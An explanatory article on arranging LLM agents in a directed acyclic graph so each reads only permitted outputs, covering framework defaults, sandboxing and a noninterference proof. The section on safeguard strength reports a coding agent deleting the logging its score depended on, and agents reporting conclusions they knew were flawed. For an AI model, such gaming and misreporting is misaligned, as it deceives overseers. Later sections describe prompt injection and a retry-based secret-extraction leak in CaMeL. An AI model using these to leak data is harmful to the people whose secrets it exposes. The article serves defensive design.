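# Limiting what LLM agents can read by arranging them in a directed acyclic graph

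## What does it mean to arrange LLM agents in a directed acyclic graph?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an LLM called with a role ("you check invoices"), an input and possibly some tools, such as web search; it returns an output. The model's context is all the text it gets in one call, including instructions, the task, messages from other agents and tool results. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training, so whoever assembles the context decides what information the agent has about the task.

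When a system splits a job among several agents, someone has to decide which outputs each agent can read. One way is to draw the agents as points connected by arrows, where each agent can read only the outputs of agents with arrows pointing to it. If no path along the arrows leads back to its start, the drawing is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

### Five agents and a client file

An imaginary advisory firm uses five agents to answer a client's question. Intake reads the client's confidential file and summarizes the case. Redactor reads Intake's summary and removes anything that would identify the client. Researcher reads Redactor's version and searches the web. Rates reads only public prices. Writer reads the outputs of Researcher and Rates, then drafts the reply.

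| Agent | Own input or tools | Parents | Ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | confidential client file | none | none |
| Redactor | none | Intake | Intake |
| Researcher | web search | Redactor | Redactor, Intake |
| Rates | public prices | none | none |
| Writer | none | Researcher, Rates | Researcher, Rates, Redactor, Intake |

An agent's parents are the agents with an arrow into it. Its ancestors are all the agents with a path of one or more arrows to it, including its parents. An agent is a descendant of each of its ancestors, so Writer is a descendant of every other agent in the firm.

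A topological order is a sequence in which every agent runs after all its parents. Every DAG has at least one, but a graph with a loop has none, because each agent in the loop would be waiting for another. The firm's graph has four topological orders, because Intake, Redactor, Researcher and Writer must run in that order and Rates can run at any point before Writer.

### The reading rule

Written out, in a notation close to that of Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems*, agent $v$ produces the answer

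$$a_v = f_v\bigl(q,\; x_v,\; \{a_u : u \in \mathrm{Pa}(v)\}\bigr).$$

Here $q$ is the task given to the whole team, $x_v$ is the agent's own input, and $\mathrm{Pa}(v)$ is the set of its parents. The function $f_v$ is the model together with its role. A model's output is partly random, so the same inputs can give different answers. Gong and colleagues use $x_v$ for the subtask assigned to the agent. *From Agents to Edges* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly, for whatever information the agent may use under fixed access rules, and a client file fits this broader sense.

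In *MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the software pastes the parents' responses after the agent's instructions and the task, in the order in which the parents ran. An agent without parents gets only the instructions and the task.

Under this rule, every agent receives the task $q$, whatever the arrows in the graph. If someone at the firm pastes the client's name into $q$, all five agents can read it. The graph can withhold the file's contents only if the file enters as Intake's own input.

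Agents also pass on only their answers, not the material behind them. Redactor reads Intake's summary, but Researcher reads only what Redactor wrote. A fact from far upstream is therefore reworded at every step, as Gong and colleagues point out, or lost along the way. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on a simple chain of four agents named Scout, Resolver, Integrator and Verifier. All four received the question, but only Scout and Resolver received documents. Each agent's messages went only to the next agent in line, so information from Scout's documents could reach Verifier only through Resolver and Integrator.

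### Where the design came from

Programmers used graphs like this long before they had language models. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) traces their history through Dryad and Spark, which process large datasets in stages, and through Airflow and dbt, which schedule and transform company data. People who had run such work as loose scripts with manual handoffs moved to explicit graphs because hidden dependencies kept breaking things. Build tools, which turn source code into programs, also use dependency graphs. Bazel's *Dependencies* distinguishes direct dependencies (parents), which are one arrow away, from transitive ones (ancestors), which can be any number of arrows away. It also distinguishes the dependencies a programmer has declared from the ones the code actually has. This second distinction applies to agents too, since information can reach an agent by a route that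 isn't in the graph.

Arrows mean different things in different pieces of this older software. In Bazel, an arrow records that one part of a program needs another in order to build or run. Apache Airflow's *DAGs* describes a graph that sets the order in which tasks run, how often to retry them and when to give up on them, but not what happens inside them. So an Airflow arrow from A to B means "run B after A", and B may still read any file it can find. Arrows in agent workflows are also ambiguous. They can stand for control, data or communication, according to the survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026). It therefore helps to distinguish the execution graph, which sets the order in which agents run, from the read graph, which shows whose outputs enter each agent's context. For example, the firm can run Rates first and Redactor third without letting Redactor read any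 of Rates's output.

For keeping secrets, the biggest difference between a classical data pipeline and a graph of LLM agents is what each step can output. The steps in a classical pipeline are mostly fixed code with known input and output formats. A model outputs free text that varies from run to run and may contain any of the text the model read.

Early teams of agents often had no explicit graph. They talked in an open-ended loop while a manager agent decided what to do next. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an industry shift from this to workflows that a developer lays out in advance. LangGraph, a popular framework for building such workflows, permits controlled loops, but acyclic designs are common. A recent example is *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for attacking open mathematical problems. Its library represents an agent as a DAG of model calls, checks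 and ordinary code, and fills in each model's prompt at run time from the outputs of upstream nodes.

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025) did the most to make the acyclic graph an explicit design for teams of agents. Its system, MacNet, puts an "actor" agent at every point and a "critic" agent on every arrow. An actor produces a piece of work, the critic on the outgoing arrow criticises it, and the next actor improves it. The agents act in topological order, and their work passes along the arrows. Qian and colleagues chose acyclic graphs because these prevent information from flowing back, so they didn't have to design a way to break loops for each new task.

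They wanted to know whether adding agents keeps improving performance, and they got more than a thousand to work together. In smaller tests with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, a randomly wired graph averaged 0.65 across four benchmarks, against 0.61 for a simple chain and 0.58 for the best rival system. To keep prompts short, they passed on only the finished piece of work and withheld the discussion that led to it. In the most densely connected graph, this makes the last agent's context grow in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square.

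MacNet is not designed for secrecy. Along each arrow, the critic and the actors exchange messages in both directions for up to three rounds, so the flow is one-way across the network as a whole but not within a connection. The discussion stays behind, but as Qian and colleagues say in a footnote, whatever an agent works into its product is passed on with it.

### Why withhold an output?

Confidentiality is the obvious reason. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, a paper from Amazon about software for running agents, give the case of a project with private source code. One agent can read the code and has no network connection. A second has access to indexes of published papers and to none of the project's files. The first sends the second a question about recent optimisation methods and gets a summary back. (That reply makes a loop between the two. In a DAG the summary would go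 to some later agent, as Researcher's findings go to Writer.)

Limiting what agents can read can be useful even when nothing is secret, because it stops them from copying each other. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents in a failed run voted on which component had caused the failure. When each agent reviewed the run alone and voted privately, the group did better than a single model acting as investigator in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to agree on the same component, often the wrong one, and letting them question each other did not recover the lost performance. The graph that keeps the votes independent has an arrow from each voter to the vote count and no arrows between voters.

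The same goes for an agent that grades. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) showed six model judges the same answer twice, once alone and once with other participants' comments on the question. With the comments, some judges rated the answer higher and others rated it lower. They compare the remedy to blinding in clinical trials, where the doctor who assesses a patient often does not know which treatment the patient had.

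In a test, an agent that can read the answers doesn't need to work them out. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recompute the results of 48 social-science papers from the original data and a description of the methods, with every number in the results tables blanked out. In preliminary versions, the models had access to the results and often just copied them.

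The last reason is to keep prompt injections out of an agent. Text from strangers may contain these planted passages, which a model treats as instructions. Eisenach and colleagues describe an agent that sorts bug reports from the public without reading them. A throwaway agent with no access to files or the network reads each report instead, and ordinary code reduces its reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". A malicious report can take over the throwaway agent, but it can only influence which of those three words the code outputs.

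### A missing arrow and a missing path

The firm's five agents make 20 ordered pairs, counting "Intake to Writer" and "Writer to Intake" separately. Arrows directly connect 4 of these pairs: Intake to Redactor, Redactor to Researcher, Researcher to Writer, and Rates to Writer. Longer paths connect another 3: Intake to Researcher, Intake to Writer, and Redactor to Writer. The remaining 13 pairs have no path from the first agent to the second.

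Much of that 13 follows from acyclicity alone. If one agent can reach another, the second cannot reach the first, so at least half of all ordered pairs in any DAG have no path. Adding a single arrow can remove this guarantee. Suppose the firm wants Intake to check the finished letter against the file and adds an arrow from Writer back to Intake. Intake, Redactor, Researcher and Writer now form a loop in which each can influence every other, and Rates reaches all four through Writer. The number of connected pairs rises from 7 to 16.

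When two agents have no arrow between them, information can still pass from one to the other if a path connects them. Intake has no arrow to Researcher, so Researcher never sees Intake's summary. But Redactor wrote its version from that summary, and if Redactor overlooks the name of the client's employer, Researcher reads it and may well type it into a search engine. The graph guarantees a redaction step but not its quality. The arrangement used by Kohler and colleagues also has such a path. The model that writes the description of the methods reads the whole paper, including the results, so they instruct it to leave the results out and then check its table descriptions for numerals.

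Intake and Rates are another matter. No chain of arrows leads from one to the other, so nothing Rates reads derives from the client file, and no blunder by Redactor can change that. (This holds if the arrows are the only routes by which text travels, which is the condition that a proof has to start from.)

Guan and colleagues think that agents lose too much information when they read only their parents' outputs, so they let each agent also read the original outputs of ancestors up to $K$ arrows away. On their benchmarks, $K = 2$ worked best. At the firm, $K = 2$ would put Intake's unredacted summary in Researcher's context, but Rates would still receive nothing from Intake, however large $K$ became, because Intake is not one of its ancestors.

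## How does software make an agent read only what the graph allows?

Rates is cut off from the client file only if all text travels along the arrows. Drawing the graph doesn't ensure this, because in some of the best-known software for running agents, the developer's graph is only an execution graph, and a separate rule determines what each agent reads.

### A graph that only sets the order

AutoGen, a framework that began at Microsoft Research, includes GraphFlow, which runs a team of agents along a directed graph. Microsoft's official guide, *GraphFlow (Workflows)*, distinguishes the execution graph from the message graph. The arrows in the execution graph control when agents run, not which messages they receive. By default, every agent receives every message.

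An example in the guide shows how easy this is to miss. A writer drafts a paragraph about climate change, two editors "independently" edit it, one for grammar and one for style, and a reviewer combines their versions. No arrow connects the editors. The guide's log of the run lists the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in each agent's prompt. The grammar editor's prompt had 144 tokens and its answer had 113. The style editor's prompt had 263 tokens, 119 more than the grammar editor's, although both had the same draft and instructions of about the same length. The extra text is almost certainly the grammar editor's answer, which would mean that the style editor read the grammar edit before making its own and the two edits were not independent.

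To restrict what an agent reads, the developer has to wrap it in a filter. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._message_filter_agent*, the filter loops over a list of permitted senders. It passes the agent all of each sender's messages, or only the first or last few, and drops messages from anyone else. The user counts as a sender, so an agent whose filter leaves out the user doesn't receive the task. If a developer asks for the last zero messages from a sender, the agent gets all of them, because the code treats a count of zero as if no count had been set.

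The filter's code doesn't use the graph's arrows, so the developer has to specify by hand what each agent can read, with one filter per agent, and keep those filters consistent with the arrows. An agent added later without a filter reads everything. Microsoft recommends filters for reducing hallucinations, saving memory and keeping agents focused, but doesn't mention secrecy.

Microsoft is replacing AutoGen with Microsoft Agent Framework, which Microsoft (2026) presents as the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, an older toolkit. When Microsoft announced the replacement, it promised that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. The project page for Microsoft's *AutoGen* now says that it is community managed and will get no new features, and directs new users to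 Agent Framework.

### Arrows that carry the data

In Agent Framework, messages travel along specific arrows in the graph, and a message's arrival starts the next step. Microsoft's migration guide contrasts this with GraphFlow, which broadcasts messages. Agent Framework's graph therefore sets both the order in which steps run and what each step reads, which sounds like the reading rule from the advisory firm's graph.

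By default, though, an arrow carries more than the last agent's answer. Microsoft's *Agent Executor* explains that in the Python version, an agent receives the "full conversation" of the agent before it, including that agent's input as well as its answer. That input already contains the full conversation of the agent one step further back, so text piles up along the chain. At the firm, Intake receives the client file and writes a summary. Redactor receives the file and the summary and writes a clean version. Researcher receives all three, so the redaction hides nothing from it, even though the graph has no arrow from Intake to Researcher.

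The developer can fix this by setting Researcher's context mode to "last_agent", which makes Researcher read only Redactor's answer. (A "custom" mode lets the developer supply a function that selects messages. The C# version has a similar default, which forwards each agent's incoming messages to the agents after it.) But the developer configures this setting on the receiving agent. Redactor still sends the whole conversation, and the software around Researcher discards most of it. If someone later connects another agent to Redactor without changing the new agent's default, that agent gets the client file.

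Microsoft chose this default so that later agents don't lose earlier context, and some users rely on it. *Python*, a change to Agent Framework's code by kartikmadan11, describes a complaint from a user who had put a step of ordinary code between agents to convert text to capitals. The step forwarded a plain string, so the next agent started with that string and none of the history. The change gave developers a way to keep the history, but those who want to withhold it can use a step that forwards only a string.

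Using the same arrows for order and for data causes a problem with Rates. A workflow begins at one step, and messages along the arrows activate the others. If the firm's workflow begins at Intake, the developer has to draw an arrow to Rates from Intake or one of its descendants just to make Rates run, and by default this arrow carries the client's data. It is better to begin the workflow with a few lines of ordinary code that send the file to Intake and only the task to Rates. Agent Framework allows this because a step can specify the recipient of each message.

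Steps can also share data without sending it along the arrows. Microsoft's page on state describes a shared store that steps can read and write. In the C# version of an email-sorting workflow in Microsoft's *Edges*, the spam detector puts the email in this store and sends only its verdict and an ID number along the arrow. The agent that drafts replies then uses the ID to fetch the email. In the Python version, the verdict sent along the arrow includes the email. Someone who checked only the messages on the arrows would therefore miss the email in the C# version.

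Each agent's conversation also persists when the same workflow object runs again, so Microsoft recommends building a new workflow object for each task. Otherwise, Redactor could start on a second client's case with the first client's case still in its context.

### A shared state that every node reads

In LangGraph, by contrast, nodes do the work and edges determine what runs next, according to the documentation from LangChain, the company behind it. Nodes read and update a shared state, which is an object with named slots. A ready-made version has one slot, a list of messages that grows as nodes add to it. With ordinary edges, every node that runs receives the shared state, so leaving out an edge doesn't hide any of that state from the nodes that run.

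The developer can split the state into slots, with each node declaring which slots it takes as input and some slots private to a few nodes. In a how-to guide from LangChain, the first node passes private data to the second, and the third has access only to the public state. A developer could build a full read graph this way by giving each arrow its own slot and having each node declare only the slots for its incoming arrows. This limits what a node reads, but the node can still write to any slot. Private slots also appear in the stream of intermediate results unless the developer hides them separately, which matters if a log or a web page displays the stream. For a single call, LangGraph's Send command avoids the shared state by starting a node with an input made for it.

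A LangGraph node is an ordinary function, so it can also receive the whole state and paste only part of it into the model's prompt, which limits the model to reading that part. But this limit is in the function's code, so a later edit can remove it without changing the graph.

An execution arrow can carry information even when the software passes no text along it. In LangGraph, a conditional edge calls a function that reads the current state and chooses the next node. If the firm runs Rates only when Intake's summary mentions investments, the fact that Rates runs reveals something about the client, even though Rates never reads the summary.

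### Checking the dependencies before the run

*Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) describes a system in which the developer lists each agent's dependencies by name. The software uses these lists to order the agents and to decide what goes into their contexts. As soon as the developer declares an agent, the software checks that every name on its list belongs to an agent declared earlier in the same group. Every arrow then runs from an earlier declaration to a later one, so loops are impossible and the software doesn't have to search for them. The order of declaration is therefore a topological order.

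The check rejects names that don't belong, but it doesn't detect a missing list. If an agent has no list, the software treats it as depending on the agent declared just before it. When all the agents in a group form such a chain, each receives the outputs of every agent before it. So if the firm declares Intake, Redactor, Researcher, Rates and Writer in that order and supplies no lists, Rates reads the answers of the first three. Giving an agent without a list no access to other agents' outputs would protect secrets better, because a forgotten list would then leave the agent short of information and someone would notice.

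Ray built the system to save tokens. On a task with 14 agents, it used 51% fewer input tokens than a hand-tuned LangGraph version, with slightly higher quality scores. Narrower contexts were one of several reasons for the saving. To save more, the software can merge several agents of a group into one model call, and by default it chooses when to do this automatically. Merged agents share one context, which removes any limits the developer set between them. A developer who needs those limits can lock the system to one call per agent.

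### A short algorithm

Left at their defaults, none of these four systems gives an agent its parents' answers and nothing else from the team. The code for doing so is short:

```
# 1. Sort the agents, and reject loops
order = empty list
while some agents are not in order:
    ready = agents not in order whose parents are all in order
    if ready is empty: stop with an error
    add ready to order

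# 2. Run them
for each agent v in order:
    context = instructions of v + task + v's own input
    for each parent u of v:
        add the contents of box (u, v) to context
    answer = new model call with context and v's tools
    for each child w of v:
        put answer in box (v, w)
```

The first part places an agent once all its parents have a place. For the firm, it begins with Intake and Rates, which have no parents, and then adds Redactor, Researcher and Writer one at a time. If there were an arrow from Writer back to Intake, only Rates would get a place. Then "ready" would be empty, and the program would stop before any model read anything.

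In the second part, each context starts empty and the code adds what the agent may read. This is safer than filtering the full history, because a mistake is more likely to leave out something the agent needs than to include something it shouldn't read. "New model call" means that no conversation carries over from an earlier run or another agent. Each arrow has its own box, and only the agent at the arrow's head gets what is in the box. If all the answers were in one folder that the agents' tools could open, any agent could read them all, regardless of what the code put in its context.

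Here is what Rates reads at the firm under this algorithm and under a shared message list, such as GraphFlow's default or LangGraph's ready-made state. In both cases, Intake opens the client file with a tool, so the file itself never enters the list.

| When Rates runs | Shared list of messages | Parents' answers only |
|---|---|---|
| first | task, public prices | task, public prices |
| after Intake | task, public prices, Intake's summary | task, public prices |
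| after Redactor | task, public prices, Intake's summary, Redactor's version | task, public prices |
| after Researcher | task, public prices, Intake's summary, Redactor's version, Researcher's findings | task, public prices |

With the shared list, what Rates reads depends on when it runs. A developer might move Rates to the end so that Writer gets fresher prices, and Rates would then read the unredacted summary. A test on the original order would not reveal this. Researcher runs after Intake in every possible order, so it always reads the unredacted summary.

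Agent Framework's default falls in between. If the workflow starts with a step that sends Rates only the task, Rates reads the task and the prices whenever it runs. Researcher still gets Intake's summary, because Redactor passes it along in the conversation.

### How strong is the limit?

The weakest way to keep Researcher from using Intake's summary is to put the summary in Researcher's context and tell it not to use it. The model has then read the text, and the text stays out of its search queries only if the model follows the instruction. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) collects reasons to doubt such safeguards. In 800 runs on tasks from published papers, the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of the analyses, was that the agent found a flaw in its own analysis but reported the conclusion unrevised.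 In another experiment, researchers scored a self-modifying coding agent on how rarely its model faked a tool call, and the agent removed the logging that the score relied on. Neither experiment tested whether agents keep information secret, but both suggest that a rule is safer where the model can't ignore or rewrite it.

Leaving the summary out of the context is much stronger. An agent can't repeat text it never received, even if it is careless or follows a planted instruction. For an agent without tools, such as Redactor, the orchestrating code controls all input during the run, so it is enough for that code to be correct. But it is easy to get the code wrong, as the defaults above show.

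An agent with tools can fetch information for itself. If Researcher can run commands on the computer that holds the client file, it can read the file directly instead of relying on Intake's summary. File permissions can prevent this by letting only some accounts open the file, and network rules can limit which addresses a program may contact. But ordinary file permissions can't separate agents that run under the same account, and all the agents may do so. For example, Microsoft notes in the migration guide that Agent Framework currently focuses on running a whole workflow in a single process. Intake and Researcher then have the same operating system rights.

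The strongest option is to run each agent, or at least its tools, in a separate process with its own restrictions. Zhou's astrophysics pipeline, built on LangGraph, does part of this by running each analyst agent's tool calls in a separate, restricted process. An operating-system sandbox lets the agents open only files on an approved list. The code that checks their work isn't on the list, so they can't alter it.

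*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) extends the idea to a chain of steps. Sandlock is a Linux tool that runs each stage of a job as a separate process with its own rules about files and network access. It connects the stages with pipes, which are one-way channels provided by the operating system's kernel. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, and a small supervisor program handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as which address a program is trying to reach. In the paper's example, the first stage is allowed to read a folder of private data and prints a file from it. The second stage converts the text to capitals and has no access to the folder. Even if an attacker takes full control of the second stage, that stage can't open the folder and receives only what the first stage sends through the pipe.

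Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a program on the laptop-class machine that Wang and Zheng used, while Docker, a common way to isolate software, was about 44 times slower. Sandlock enforced the rules in all ten of their checks, including one where a stage tried to read a directory that only its sibling could open. These were simple tests of whether the rules work, and nobody tried hard to break them. Sandlock doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel or against side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing. When several hostile parties share a machine, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

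Network rules are awkward for agents that call a model over the internet. If Redactor's whole process runs in the sandbox, the sandbox must allow a connection to the model's provider. Sandlock can permit only that address, but Wang and Zheng point out that the same address might lead to services that an attacker controls. Sandlock can enforce finer rules for particular web paths, but the sandboxed program must then trust an extra security certificate so that Sandlock can inspect encrypted traffic. Alternatively, the orchestrating program can make the model calls itself and confine only the commands that an agent issues.

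An agent with tools needs both isolation and controlled context assembly. To keep Intake's summary from Researcher, the orchestrating code must leave it out of Researcher's prompt, and the sandbox must stop Researcher from opening the file.

Wang and Zheng state that Sandlock limits what a stage can reach, but not what it writes into the pipe. The developer must also decide what each stage needs access to, and Sandlock will enforce a poor division of access just as it would a good one. At the firm, Sandlock could ensure that nothing from the client file reaches Researcher except through Redactor's pipe, but not that Redactor has removed everything it should.

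## What is guaranteed when no path connects two agents?

If the orchestrating code and the sandboxes work, each agent receives information from the rest of the team only through its incoming arrows. The client file then provably has no effect on Rates, because no path leads from Intake to Rates. The proof holds however the models behave, but it depends on conditions that are easy to break.

### The guarantee and its proof

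The reading rule made each agent's answer depend on the task, the agent's own input and its parents' answers. A model also picks its words partly at random, so the proof needs one more ingredient:

$$a_v = f_v\bigl(q,\; x_v,\; \{a_u : u \in \mathrm{Pa}(v)\},\; r_v\bigr).$$

Here $r_v$ stands for the random numbers that the software draws while agent $v$ works. Because $f_v$ takes these numbers as an input, the same four inputs always give the same output.

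Suppose an agent $u$ has a secret in its own input, and the task, the other agents' inputs, the graph and the random numbers don't depend on that secret. Then changing the secret can affect only what $u$ and its descendants receive or produce. Computer scientists call this property noninterference.

The proof compares two runs of the team with different secrets and everything else the same, including the random numbers. An outsider is an agent that is neither $u$ nor a descendant of $u$. All of an outsider's parents are outsiders too, because an arrow from $u$ or one of its descendants would make the agent a descendant of $u$.

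We can go through the outsiders in topological order. The first has no parents, because any parent of an outsider is also an outsider and would come earlier. It reads only the task and its own input, which are the same in both runs, and it draws the same random numbers, so it gives the same answer. Each later outsider may also read answers from earlier outsiders, but those are the same in both runs too, so its own answer doesn't change.

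The two runs match for every set of random numbers, so the secret doesn't change the probability of any outcome. The proof covers all the outsiders at once, so they can't learn the secret by pooling what they have read.

The proof doesn't depend on what $f_v$ does. Even if Intake were careless, or followed a planted instruction to pass the file to everyone, Rates would still read the same prices. A more capable model doesn't weaken the guarantee unless it finds a route outside the graph.

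At the firm, the only outsider for Intake's secret is Rates, which has no parents, so the proof takes one step. The firm could swap one client's file for another's, and Rates would give the same answer to the last character if it drew the same random numbers. The same reasoning works for secrets held by the other agents:

| Secret given to | Agents it may affect | Agents it cannot affect |
|---|---|---|
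| Intake | Redactor, Researcher, Writer | Rates |
| Redactor | Researcher, Writer | Intake, Rates |
| Researcher | Writer | Intake, Redactor, Rates |
| Rates | Writer | Intake, Redactor, Researcher |
| Writer | none | Intake, Redactor, Researcher, Rates |

The last column has 13 entries, one for each pair of agents without a path.

### An old idea in computer security

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file or send a message. It could also hide the data in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program notices the slowdown. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson thought this impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating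 system can leak data. He settled on a rule that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Restrictions therefore spread from each program to the ones it calls, much as a secret can spread from an agent to all its descendants.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) sorts data into classes. Information flows from one class to another when information in the first affects the value of information in the second. Permitted flows have to be transitive, because a rule against copying $a$ to $c$ achieves nothing if a program may copy $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class that may receive information from both.

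A companion paper, *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies* (Denning, Denning and Graham, 1976), shows how to get such an ordering from a list of permitted flows. It replaces each class with the set of all classes that may send it information, including itself. For the firm, Intake becomes {Intake}, Redactor becomes {Intake, Redactor}, Rates becomes {Rates}, and Writer becomes the set of all five names. Information can get from one agent to another exactly when the second agent's set includes all of the first agent's set. Rates's set doesn't include Intake, so information can't get from Intake to Rates.

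*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the term "noninterference". One group of users doesn't interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. This holds if deleting all the first group's commands from the history wouldn't change what the second group sees. The definition describes what security requires without mentioning passwords, permissions or any other mechanism, so it can be used to judge mechanisms.

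Language models involve randomness, unlike Goguen and Meseguer's machine, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares probabilities of outcomes. It defines a small programming language for agents and proves a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that prompt a model to write code and then run that code. The proof, which was checked by computer, is far more complex than the one above because a program's next step can be determined while it runs, whereas the firm's graph is fixed before anything runs.

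### How the proof can fail

The formula leaves out anything that an agent reads by other means. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) use a very similar formula for their system at Meta, in which a controller assigns work to other agents. They warn that the formula describes an interface and not a pure function, because an agent that writes code may also read files that the formula doesn't list. Their system records which earlier outputs it gave to each agent. This record is always acyclic, since an agent can receive only outputs that already exist, but they note that it may miss some information channels. The lack of cycles in a diagram is therefore no evidence that the diagram is complete. In *PRISM* (2026), for example, agents add their outputs to a shared buffer that all later agents read, so a diagram with arrows only between neighbours would omit most of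 the real connections.

A theorem in Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) gives a practical way to look for missing arrows. The designer lists every place where text can be stored, such as message boxes, files and databases, and notes which agents can write to it and which can read it. If one agent can write where another can read, the graph must have an arrow from the first to the second. A folder that Intake can write to and Rates can read fails this check. The theorem assumes that the software enforces the listed permissions. The check covers only storage, so it would miss a signal sent by slowing the machine down. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

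The task text must also be the same in both runs. This condition fails if the text includes the client's name, or if an orchestrator reads the file first and words the task to suit the case.

The graph must not depend on the secret either. If a planning agent reads the client file and then decides which agents to create and how to connect them, the arrows reveal something about the client. Rushby describes a similar flaw in an influential military security model of the 1970s. The model controlled information flow through files, but not through the table that recorded who could open them, and two of its rules for changing permissions allowed leaks.

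Even with a fixed graph, the decision to run an agent can carry information. If the firm runs Rates only for clients with investments, the fact that Rates ran reveals that the client has investments. Not running an agent can also carry information, as Denning's example of a program that sets $b$ to 0 if $a$ is 0 and otherwise does nothing shows. If $b$ starts at 1 and is still 1 at the end, then $a$ isn't 0, although the program never wrote to $b$. Garby and colleagues found this kind of leak in CaMeL, a leading defence against prompt injection that tracks where each value in an agent's program came from. If a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program changes it, but not when the program leaves it unchanged.

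Retries can turn a small leak into a large one. Whether CaMeL's security policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, in which case the outcome reveals one bit. CaMeL runs its tracking inside a retry loop that it doesn't track, so an attacker can repeat this and extract the whole secret bit by bit.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) limits both problems by having a model write the complete plan before any tool runs. The program that carries out the plan can't add, remove or reorder steps, and no results or error messages go back to the planner for another try. A plan can still branch on data. SPA treats each branch as a flow of information from the value that decides it to the steps that depend on that value, and checks it like any other flow.

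Crashes can also reveal information, because if Intake fails on some files and the program then stops, Rates never runs. Garby and colleagues limit this leak in their language. What an observer sees with two different secrets can differ by at most the probability that the program fails to finish, averaged over the two secrets. If Intake crashed on 2% of runs with one file and 4% with another, and nothing else went wrong, the difference would be at most 3 percentage points.

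Timing can affect what an agent reads. Suppose Rates starts when Intake finishes, and Intake takes longer on a longer file. Market prices change by the minute, so the length of the file influences which prices Rates reads. The firm can prevent this by saving the prices before Intake starts.

The proof covers a single run that starts with nothing left over from earlier ones. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds another input to its model of an agent, memory that persists across tasks and sessions. Suppose that Writer saves a few lessons from each case in a memory that all the agents can read, and on Tuesday Rates reads a note about Monday's client. In a diagram with separate points for each day's agents, this is an arrow from Monday's Writer to Tuesday's Rates. Rates can keep notes between runs and still be protected from Intake, although Lampson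 required a confined program to have no memory at all. If only Rates can write its notes, they derive only from earlier tasks and prices, and nothing from Intake's files can get into them.

Finally, agents must not share a random number generator. A generator produces a fixed sequence from a starting number. If Intake uses more of that sequence on a long file, Rates starts at a different place in it and may give a different answer. Each agent should have its own generator, with a starting number that doesn't depend on the file. Giving every agent the same starting number is less serious, because Rates would still behave the same way whatever the file contained. But someone who knew Rates's random numbers would also know Intake's, and could recover anything Intake had disguised with them, such as an account number with a random number added to it.

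### Influence and inference

Noninterference means that changing the file would change nothing Rates reads. It doesn't mean that Rates can't guess what is in the file.

Suppose the client is quietly buying up a small mining company, which pushes up its share price. The file describes the plan, and Rates sees the price. Say that 1% of small companies are takeover targets, but that the figure is 25% among those whose price has suddenly jumped. Rates could then raise its estimate of the chance of a takeover from 1% to 25% without reading the file. Editing the file wouldn't change the price, so the file has no influence on Rates. The file and Rates's estimate are correlated because the client's purchases shaped both.

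Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It measures this kind of correlation, so it can be above zero even without any influence. The graph guarantees that it is zero only if the secret is also statistically independent of the task and of the outsiders' own inputs.

Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach doesn't address secrets that someone infers, by logic or statistics, from information they are allowed to have. McLean draws a related distinction in *Security Models and Information Flow*, where he argues that nondeducibility, a rival definition of security based on what an observer can deduce, is about information sharing rather than information flow.

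Influence can be hard to tell from inference in practice. If an employee reads the file and picks out the prices that matter for this client, Rates sees only public numbers, but the choice of numbers depends on the file. That influence breaks the condition on Rates's own input. One test is whether Rates would have read something else if the file had been different and everything else the same.

Inference is harmless or even the aim in some uses of a graph. In the recomputation test by Kohler and colleagues, a successful agent's numbers closely match the hidden results, and the test is meaningful only because the match comes from the agent's own work. Correlation is more of a problem when the aim is independent judgement. Two voters with no path between them can't copy each other, but they may well make the same mistake if they run on the same model and read the same evidence.

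### What acyclicity contributes

In a loop, every agent can reach every other, so a secret given to one may affect them all, and they count as one group under the guarantee. Denning reached the same conclusion about classes of data. If information may flow both ways between two classes, one is redundant, because anything in one can move to the other. In the worked example by Denning and colleagues, three classes that form a cycle merge into one.

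This merging turns any graph into an acyclic graph of groups, so the proof can go through it group by group. With the extra arrow that lets Intake check Writer's letter, every agent except Rates falls into one group. The client file still can't affect Rates, which is upstream of that group. The firm loses the protection inside the group, and only 4 of the 13 guarantees remain, all of them for Rates. A manager agent that reads every answer and gives instructions to every agent would put the whole team in one group and leave no guarantees.

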